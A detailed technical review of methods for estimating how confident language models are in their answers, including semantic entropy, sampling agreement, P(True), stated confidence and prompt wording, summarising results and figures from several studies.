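*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which counts different wordings of the same answer as one answer. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94, but merging the two that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33.

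A smaller language model decides whether two answers mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues then added up the answering model's probabilities for the texts in each group instead of counting answers. Their entropy formula averaged −ln(p_g) with equal weight for every group, which would give 1.34 for the 6–3–1 split. The later version weights each group by its probability, as in the formula above.

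The researchers tested OPT-30B, a base model, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage. Counting the groups gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia the number of different answers provided most of the information. The researchers graded answers by word overlap, which can favour some confidence methods over others, but they report that the results held with exact matching.

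Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a broader test with six tuned models and five datasets. The models answered each question ten times in full sentences, and GPT-3.5 grouped the answers by meaning. The models generated the graded answer separately, at a temperature of 0.1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. A version that only counts the answers in each group, as in the bridge example, did about as well and needs no token probabilities.

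Agreement is harder to measure in longer texts because two paragraphs may agree on some facts and differ on others. For 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy of the answers, averaged over each claim's questions, separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. With so few claims, the result illustrates the method more than it establishes how well it works.

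### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature changes agreement directly. If the three bridge answers were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the leading answer's probability to 0.78, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.47. Changing the temperature doesn't change the information about the bridge stored in the model. Agreement that is calibrated at one temperature will therefore usually be miscalibrated at another.

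Temperature affects the ranking less. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of answers at low temperatures against their variety at high ones. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), semantic entropy for a small tuned Llama model had an AUROC of 0.816, 0.826 and 0.821 at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures made it less common for all the samples to fall into one group, but they didn't consistently improve AUROC, and the best setting depended on the dataset.

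The number of samples limits how finely agreement can distinguish between questions. Two samples allow only scores of 0.5 and 1, and ten allow steps of 0.1. Agreement also varies by chance. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 0.15, which falls to 0.07 with fifty samples. Ten samples will miss an alternative with a probability of 0.1 in 35% of cases, so all ten can agree even though the model sometimes answers differently. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for a good ranking, but calibrated percentages require more precision.

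### Errors in grouping

If two of the six correct bridge answers read "19 March 1932" and the software puts them in a separate group, agreement drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and entropy rises to 1.28. If the software instead merges the 1930 and 1932 answers, agreement rises to 0.9 and entropy falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case of the first kind. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether a date and a year are "the same answer" depends on what the user wants to know, so no grouping rule is right for every purpose.

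Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping ten answers with the same meaning takes nine comparisons, so at 92.7% accuracy about half of these groups would contain a mistake if the errors were independent. The true share is probably lower, because many short answers are word-for-word identical. Answers that are numbers or option letters largely avoid the problem, which is one reason results on them may not extend to open-ended answers.

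### Why a repeated mistake looks certain

When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0, just as they would be if every sample gave the correct answer. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the mistake, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could produce something different. For instance, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. The researchers state that their method does not detect consistent errors learned from the training data.

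*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides total uncertainty into the spread of answers under one given model and doubt about whether that model is the right one. Semantic entropy measures only the spread. The doubt would show up as disagreement among different models that all fit the training data, which is very hard to estimate for large language models.

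Repeated mistakes are common enough to matter. In the 2023 experiment, OPT's ten sampled answers formed an average of 1.77 groups on the CoQA questions it got wrong. For the average to be that far below two, at least 23% of those questions must have produced a single group. Some of these may be grading or grouping errors, but the rest are mistakes that semantic entropy could not flag. *HACK* (2025) also finds hallucinations with low semantic entropy in Mistral models, and more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Lowering the temperature to get better answers can therefore hide some errors.

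### Calibration on long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues ran the largest recent test of agreement. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 tuned and reasoning models to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses to each prompt. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They applied every confidence method to the same stored responses and judged only sampling agreement well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale, and a method that multiplied confidences over all the tokens gave scores near zero. The study left out semantic entropy, partly because it takes a lot of computation on long answers, so the result supports only the simpler agreement measure.

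The study's design may make agreement look better than it is. On multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately, and a response's confidence was the share of the ten responses that reached the same verdict. With only two possible verdicts, part of the calibration curve is automatic. If eight responses reject an option and such majorities are right 80% of the time, the two that accept it are right 20% of the time. The arithmetic questions lack this symmetry, but agreement still rose with accuracy on them.

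The other feature is the summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A channel that is right 55%, 65% and 75% of the time at confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a perfect correlation but is overconfident in the top two bins. Müller and colleagues also rely on the individual calibration plots, which are better evidence. They used one fixed temperature, arguing that temperature mainly changes how varied the responses are, but agreement is a measure of that variety.

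Nakkiran and colleagues found a less favourable pattern in more than 650 evaluations with fifty samples each. Agreement was well calibrated in base models that answered directly, but tuned models were often overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics, agreement was too low, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the errors are scattered over many numbers, the most common of fifty answers will nearly always be correct, but agreement will stay at about 0.6, which is the reliability of one attempt rather than of the vote.

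The two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of samples, so it isn't clear why they disagree. Agreement is probably the best starting point among the methods Müller and colleagues tested, but anyone reading it as a percentage should first check it on labelled questions. Training can also improve its calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards agreement among correct samples and disagreement among incorrect ones. The method cut average ECE on four datasets by up to 57%.

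### Mixing agreement with stated confidence

Agreement and stated confidence can also be combined. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks, of which three were in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects and six grouped as humanities. They generated ten responses per question, each with a chain of reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these ten to simulate generating fewer responses.

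They compared three scores for the most common answer in a set, with ties broken at random: the average confidence stated by the responses that gave this answer, agreement, and an equal mix of the two. The table shows AUROC on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
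| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

In all three groups, the combined measure did better with two samples than either of its components did with eight. With equal numbers of samples, it did better than both components on all 17 tasks.

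The two-sample mix did not always beat eight samples of a single measure. Agreement over eight samples scored 90.0 to the mix's 89.5 on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, and 66.8 to 65.4 in law. Stated confidence added little to the mix in law because it was barely better than chance there, at 57.4 from one sample and 59.4 from eight. On GPQA, eight averaged confidences beat the mix by 80.8 to 80.3. With up to eight samples, agreement also overtook stated confidence on AIME and in law, physics and engineering, although Del and colleagues write that it never does. Their claim does hold for the three averages.

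AIME has a large effect on the mathematics column because it counts for a third of the average. It is also the noisiest task, since gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of the problems, which left only two or three errors to rank. Without AIME, the mathematics average is 73.7 for one stated confidence, 81.2 for eight and 81.6 for the two-sample mix. The gain from adding a second sample and mixing is then 7.9 points instead of 12.9, much closer to the 6.4 points in STEM and humanities. The mix's lead over eight averaged confidences shrinks to 0.4 points.

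Differences in metrics and models may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Müller and colleagues, who found stated confidence unreliable and agreement good. One study measured calibration and the other ranking, and a confidence measure can be poorly calibrated but still rank answers well. Müller and colleagues also saw the best stated confidence in reasoning models, particularly the gpt-oss family, and Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models.

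### Why the mix helps

With two samples, agreement is either 0.5 or 1, so it only sorts questions into two classes. It does that well, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so an answer picked at random from the two is correct at most half the time. But agreement can't rank the questions within a class, which stated confidence can do.

An agreeing pair with an average stated confidence of a scores 0.5 + a/2, and a conflicting pair whose chosen answer has a stated confidence of b scores 0.25 + b/2. The conflicting pair ranks higher only if b exceeds a by more than 0.5, which should be rare when most stated confidences are high. In practice, questions with agreeing answers usually rank above those with conflicting answers, and stated confidence orders the questions within each group. This helps explain why Del and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered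 as long as both signals were included.

Mixing the two signals can help only if they contain different information. Del and colleagues compared how the signals ranked the questions and found that the rankings were least similar with few samples and in mathematics, where mixing helped most. They suggest that the signals start out distinct and converge as samples are added. Noise could also produce some of this pattern, because two noisy estimates correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, and averaging over more samples reduces the noise. Stated confidence is noisy, since *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* finds that it often differs between samples with the same answer.

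How much the signals overlap also depends on the model and the questions. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with semantic entropy from five samples. The two were usually more closely related in tuned models than in base models, and on TriviaQA than on CoQA. The gain from combining the signals, found in three reasoning models, may therefore differ in other models.

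### Whether the gain is worth the extra samples

Sampling a second answer roughly doubles the number of tokens generated per question. In Müller and colleagues' data, reasoning models wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, so taking two samples instead of one adds about 4,200 tokens per question, and taking eight adds about 29,000.

In STEM, the two-sample mix lowers the share of pairs of right and wrong answers that are ranked in the wrong order from 26% to 20%. Six more samples lower it only to 18%. The second sample is worth running if missing an error is much worse than having to run the model again, as it might be in a medical or legal setting. The next six are much harder to justify if they are used only to estimate confidence.

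Extra samples can also improve accuracy. Voting over eight samples raised it from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics and from 79.1% to 81.0% in STEM. Voting over two doesn't help, because ties are broken at random. A system that already samples eight answers for accuracy can measure agreement with almost no extra computation, and should collect stated confidence as well.

The mix still isn't a probability. If two samples conflict and the chosen one states 90%, the mix is 0.70, although such answers are right at most half the time. Del and colleagues measured only AUROC, so using the mix as a percentage would require rescaling it on labelled questions.

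Some substitutes for repeated sampling need less compute but require access to the model's internal activations. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) describes a line of work that trains a small probe to estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single response. Because the probe approximates semantic entropy, it should also miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

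## Experiments that ask a model whether its own answer is true

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model repeats every time. Asking the model to check its answer might reveal the mistake, if the model can recognize that the answer is wrong even though it would still give it. P(True) is the standard way to ask.

### How to compute P(True)

Researchers show a model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the two replies. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the replies "(A) True" and "(B) False" and compared the probabilities of the letters, while other researchers compare those of the words.

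The normalized score, which divides the probability of "True" by the total for both replies, depends only on the difference between their logits:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L_True − L_False)))

If the logit of "True" is higher by 2, the confidence is 0.88. If the logits are equal, it is 0.5.

Measuring P(True) involves asking the model in words about correctness, as a request for a percentage does, but taking the confidence from token probabilities. The proposed answer is now part of the prompt, so "George Washington" no longer loses probability to alternative wordings such as "Washington". The score is also continuous, which avoids the many ties among stated percentages. However, it is still the probability of a word, and the procedure doesn't ensure that it matches the model's accuracy.

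Like option letters, "True" and "False" can each appear as several different tokens and may not come first in the reply. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the common variants of each word. When a reply starts with formatting or with the token that opens a model's reasoning, one method in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) checks later tokens.

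### The first experiments, on base models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia and arithmetic questions, filled in missing words, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short programs. They then judged their own answers.

With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well, but its values were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, although almost all the arithmetic answers scored above that. (The paper calls this setting "zero-shot" because the examples didn't come from the test sets.)

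Replacing the fixed examples with 20 graded ones from the same task improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. One likely reason is that the graded answers show roughly how often the model is right on that task, which helps set the overall level of the scores but gives little information about any particular answer. Rescaling the scores using labelled questions does something similar, and both methods require someone to grade answers first.

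Showing the model five of its own samples also improved performance on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less on programs and written mathematics solutions. In the paper's example, the prompt lists James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, then asks whether Monroe was the third US president. Because the list shows which answers the model repeats, this version of P(True) partly measures sampling agreement. It also requires several samples.

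Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues connect this to the intuition that "verification is often easier than generation". But they also found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger one's. A capable model's mistakes tend to be plausible, and it has to judge those mistakes when it checks its own answers.

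### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(IK), short for "I know", which is easy to confuse with P(True). P(IK) is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the share of answers that were correct. Because P(IK) doesn't depend on a particular answer, it can't show which of two conflicting answers is better.

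After training on TriviaQA alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on missing-word questions. Adding arithmetic, programming and missing-word questions to the training raised the AUROC to 0.75 on school mathematics and 0.85 on missing-word questions. On unfamiliar tasks, P(IK) was often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. It changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

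P(IK) could measure only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers trained P(IK) in two models of the same size that had learned from different data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The model that answered correctly had an average P(IK) of 0.46 or 0.48, depending on which model it was, compared with 0.41 for the other. P(IK) therefore reflects some knowledge specific to the model, but the small gap suggests that much of the score reflects general difficulty.

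### P(True) after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) with two kinds of stated confidence in their six pairs of base and tuned models. For each MMLU question, they asked about all four options in turn. The stated confidence was either a percentage or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. These are the average ECE values:

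| Model and format | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, without chat template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, in chat, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, in chat, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

P(True) had the lowest average error in every format. In the normal chat format, with the answer in the model's turn, it beat the percentage in all six models and the phrase in all but Gemma 3 4B. Tuning made all three measures worse on average. Tao and colleagues found the opposite for stated confidence in Qwen3 models, but they scored only the answer each model chose, while three quarters of the answers in this experiment are wrong by design.

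That design also makes the errors look very large. A model that was 100% confident in every option would get an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B's percentages came close, with 0.713. In the normal chat format, the average confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, although only one option can be right.

A constant confidence of 25%, regardless of the question, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875 on these options. P(True) had a slightly better average Brier score of 0.163 in the base models, but its raw values in the tuned models in chat were worse than the constant, with an average of 0.297. The token probabilities of the option letters had a lower average ECE than P(True) in the same format, 0.220, but they had a built-in advantage because they can't add up to more than 100%, whereas four separate P(True) values can.

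The table's last two rows show whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Moving the same option from the model's turn to the user's message lowered average confidence by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2's confidence also fell, by 8, 11 and 22 points respectively. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence.

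The recommendation is easy to follow and will probably reduce overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. The wording changed from "your answer" to "the answer" when the position changed, and at least three of the four options placed in the model's turn were answers it hadn't chosen. The researchers also didn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the lower confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

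### Comparison with the answer's own probability

The second query is worth making only if P(True) improves on scores already available. Phalod tested this on five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, the software computed the probability of each option's text, chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, and asked the same model whether that option was correct.

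Phalod compared P(True) with two scores that need no second query. One applies a softmax to the options' average token log-probabilities, and the other to their summed token log-probabilities. Qwen2.5 7B's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, differ sharply from its results on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions.

| Score | ARC AUROC | ARC AURC | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA AURC |
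|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.555 | 0.364 | 0.593 | 0.416 |
| Summed log-probability | 0.753 | 0.154 | 0.742 | 0.266 |
| P(True) | 0.886 | 0.143 | 0.667 | 0.371 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranks the answers much better than the average does, but its AURC is only slightly better than the sum's. On TruthfulQA, the sum wins clearly without the second query. (The sum can choose different options from the average, so its AURC also reflects a difference in accuracy.)

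Phalod suggests that a model may notice a mistake in its reasoning but still accept a fluent false statement. The two datasets differ in too many ways to establish this, and the results varied between models. TinyLlama's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so the wrong answer usually got the higher score. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, rewording the check raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

The large gain on ARC-Challenge may also overstate how much P(True) helps with answers that a model writes itself. In this test, the average log-probability instead selected an answer from the given options, and it selected the right one only 60% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B. P(True) could therefore catch mistakes caused by the scoring rule rather than by the model's lack of knowledge.

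Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested free-text answers instead, using GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral 3 3B on three datasets. P(True) had a higher AUROC than length-normalized likelihood in four of the six cases, and a lower one for both models on medical exam questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.527 for likelihood, so P(True) doesn't always do badly on misconceptions. These comparisons are only approximate because P(True) scored a single greedy answer and the likelihood method used four samples.

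GPT-4.1, the larger model, was not consistently better than Ministral at judging its own answers. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly, but its AUROC for P(True) was 0.622, compared with 0.669 for Ministral.

Kapikiran and colleagues also had the models choose among their own sampled answers, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Using the probability of that option as a warning raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their models chose "none of the above" too rarely, which lowered accuracy. Kapikiran and colleagues' software never accepts that option as the answer, so a bias against it doesn't reduce accuracy, and its probability can still rise when all the answers look doubtful.

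### What changes when a user replies

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured several kinds of confidence before and after a follow-up message. The main P(True) results come from Qwen2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. In one condition, the user asked the model to answer again. In another, the user said the answer was wrong and suggested an incorrect alternative.

| Score | Average change when asked again | AUROC, first answer | AUROC after a wrong suggestion |
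|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.007 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | +0.14 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | 0.564 | 0.729 |

Asking the model again gives it no new evidence, so its confidence should change little. P(True) barely changed, while likelihood rose and stated confidence fell. P(True) also changed by no more than 0.03 in four other models.

The wrong suggestion made the model abandon 30 right answers. On those questions, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. The model gave incorrect answers but assigned them a low probability of being true, so P(True) provided information that the answers didn't. This also explains why P(True) kept its high AUROC after the suggestion.

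Asking the model again did little to correct its mistakes. Tran followed 81 answers that were wrong at first and still wrong after one repeat. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When Tran allowed the model to abstain, it did so on 94% of these persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

New information worked much better. Stating the correct answer fixed 75–95% of the persistent errors, depending on the phrasing. A sentence retrieved from reference documents fixed 67% of them when it contained the answer and 5% when it didn't.

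### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

Stated confidence may rank answers poorly because it depends mostly on the question. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question, placed each answer in the prompt, and recorded the model's probability for each confidence value it could state. They then compared these probabilities for every pair of answers. Most differences were close to zero, and the researchers conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

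The conclusion is probably too strong. A good measure would give the same confidence to two wordings of the same answer, or to two equally doubtful answers, so some of the small differences are to be expected. Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence was much lower when they supplied an absurd answer instead of a plausible one.

*ADVICE* provides better evidence from a training experiment. Seo and colleagues took 4,000 TriviaQA questions and kept those that the model answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one and trained the model to state different confidences for the two. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, which was not part of the training. A prompt that told the model to consider its answer raised the AUROC only to 0.60 and 0.53.

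The model can therefore learn to take its answer into account, although this doesn't prove that ignoring the answer caused the original overconfidence. ConfTuner, another method, which trains stated confidence with a version of the Brier score, did even better on all three datasets with Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA compared with 0.77 for ADVICE.

Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that stated confidence depends on the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds a much stronger confidence signal just after the answer than just before it, and concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a small Qwen model's wrong answers with other answers, and confidence fell even when the replacement was also wrong. The paper concludes that stated confidence depends on the answer the model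 has committed to but hardly on whether that answer is correct. This fits the evidence better than the view that confidence is completely independent of the answer, and it would explain why a model can be very confident in its own mistakes.

### When a second question adds information

A check is useful only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

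a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are right 69% of the time, a gain of 9 points. If the check also accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the gain is zero.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured this gain across 37 models and nine benchmarks. The checking model wrote out its reasoning and then a verdict, so the experiment tests the underlying argument rather than P(True). Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models from a different family. The more similar the two models' answers were, the smaller the gain. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or related models had written.

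Reasoning models may gain little from checking their own answers because they have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Such phrases don't prove that a model really checked its work, but the pattern fits the small gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

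The gain also depended on the type of question and was largest for mathematical and logical tasks. A model can check that 952 − 55 = 897 by adding 55 to 897. This is a different calculation, so it may not repeat a mistake made in the subtraction. Dates often cannot be checked by a second method. If a model has learned the wrong year for a bridge's opening, it will probably confirm the mistake, because the check relies on the same faulty memory.

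Checking can still help with facts if the model recognizes an answer that it can't reliably produce, much as people recognize a name they couldn't recall. Earlier work found no such advantage for Qwen2 on Natural Questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found one, but only when the number of times the models had seen the facts fell within a certain range. This would make sense if models can neither recall nor recognize facts they have hardly seen, and can do both with facts they have seen many times.

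## Experiments on how the question about confidence is worded

Stated confidence depends on how the user asks for it. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same SciQ questions with several prompts, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.065 to 0.340. Testing a single prompt therefore can't establish how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is.

### The main prompts

The first three examples below come from Tian and colleagues, and the last three from Xiong and colleagues. The full prompts also specify an output format so that software can extract the answer and the confidence number.

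| Way of asking | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct" |
| Number in a second turn, after the answer | "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" |
| Several guesses | "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct" |
| Reasoning first | "Read the question, analyze step by step, provide your answer and your confidence" |
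| Number in a new chat | "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" |
| Instruction to be cautious | "You are a cautious GPT" |

When the model gives several guesses, Tian and colleagues keep the one with the highest stated probability.

### Answers, scale and ranking

Changing the prompt can change the model's answers, raise or lower all its stated confidence levels, or make them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence every time is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and its stated confidence doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones.

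| Effect of the new prompt | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Better answers | 85 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Lower numbers | 60 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Better ranking | 60 | 90% if right, 70% if wrong | 0.34 | 1 |

The only prompt that helps a user find the errors has the worst expected calibration error (ECE), so a study also needs a ranking metric, which measures whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Kim and Kang point out that studies of prompts usually change the answers along with the wording. To separate the effect on confidence from the effect on accuracy, a study has to keep the answers fixed or report accuracy for each prompt.

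### Several guesses and a second turn

These are GPT-3.5's results on SciQ from the experiment by Tian and colleagues. AUC is again the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, so it depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

| Prompt | ECE | ECE, rescaled | Brier, rescaled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.744 |
| Two guesses | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.766 |
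| Four guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.763 |
| One guess, number in second turn | 0.340 | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.677 |
| Two guesses, numbers in second turn | 0.169 | 0.040 | 0.201 | 0.768 |
| Four guesses, numbers in second turn | 0.130 | 0.046 | 0.211 | 0.729 |
| Reasoning, one guess, number in second turn | 0.323 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.683 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE by 0.169. After temperature scaling, the difference in ECE was only 0.033, and the Brier score and AUC barely differed, so most of the gain came from a change in the scale of the stated confidence. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A simpler explanation is that the probability is split among four guesses, which leaves less for the top one.

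Asking for four guesses also seems to have generally lowered the other models' stated confidence. It gave a lower ECE than asking for one guess for all five models on both SciQ and TruthfulQA, where the one-guess ECE was at least 0.196. On TriviaQA, where the one-guess ECE was already below 0.08, the ECE fell slightly for two models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. The AUC fell in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and rose in five. Tian and colleagues don't report accuracy for each prompt, so it isn't clear whether the lower AUCs came from worse ranking or from worse answers.

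Asking for the number in a second turn had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5. With one guess, the rescaled Brier score was 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 0.5. GPT-3.5 probably gave a confidence of exactly 1 for many wrong answers, which temperature scaling can't correct. The answers may have changed too, because the first turn of this prompt doesn't mention probability.

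When the model gave its confidence in a second turn, adding reasoning slightly lowered the ECE on all three datasets. The prompt with reasoning had a higher ECE than the plain one-guess prompt (0.323 against 0.234), but most of that increase comes from asking for the confidence in a second turn. Two other versions with reasoning, including one that asked GPT-3.5 to reason about the probability itself, didn't noticeably improve calibration.

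### When better answers lower the calibration error

Xiong and colleagues report accuracy, which makes the effect of reasoning much easier to interpret. The table shows GPT-3.5's results with the plain prompt, then with the reasoning prompt. The fourth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which estimates the average confidence of an overconfident model.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
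|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.28 → 0.80 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Dates | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| General knowledge | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Law | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.55 → 0.56 |

The average stated confidence stayed near 0.9 throughout, while ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose. On business ethics, accuracy fell by six points and ECE rose by seven. The prompt changed the answers but barely changed the stated confidence, as Xiong and colleagues also conclude. In an extreme case, GPT-4 with the reasoning prompt got 93.6% of the mathematics questions right and stated 100% confidence on every question, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its confidence gave no information about which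 answers were wrong.

Asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses worked differently. On business ethics, accuracy stayed at 67%, while ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73. On law and general knowledge, accuracy fell by three to five points, but ECE still fell and AUROC rose by eight or nine points. Here the numbers came down and the ranking improved as well, which is a better result than Tian and colleagues found. There was more room for improvement, since the plain prompt's ranking was close to chance, and the business ethics set has only about 100 questions. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this prompt on mathematics and dates.)

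No prompt was best everywhere. Asking for several guesses did best overall on GPT-3.5, while asking about the answer in a new chat gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4. The new chat may help by avoiding the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe.

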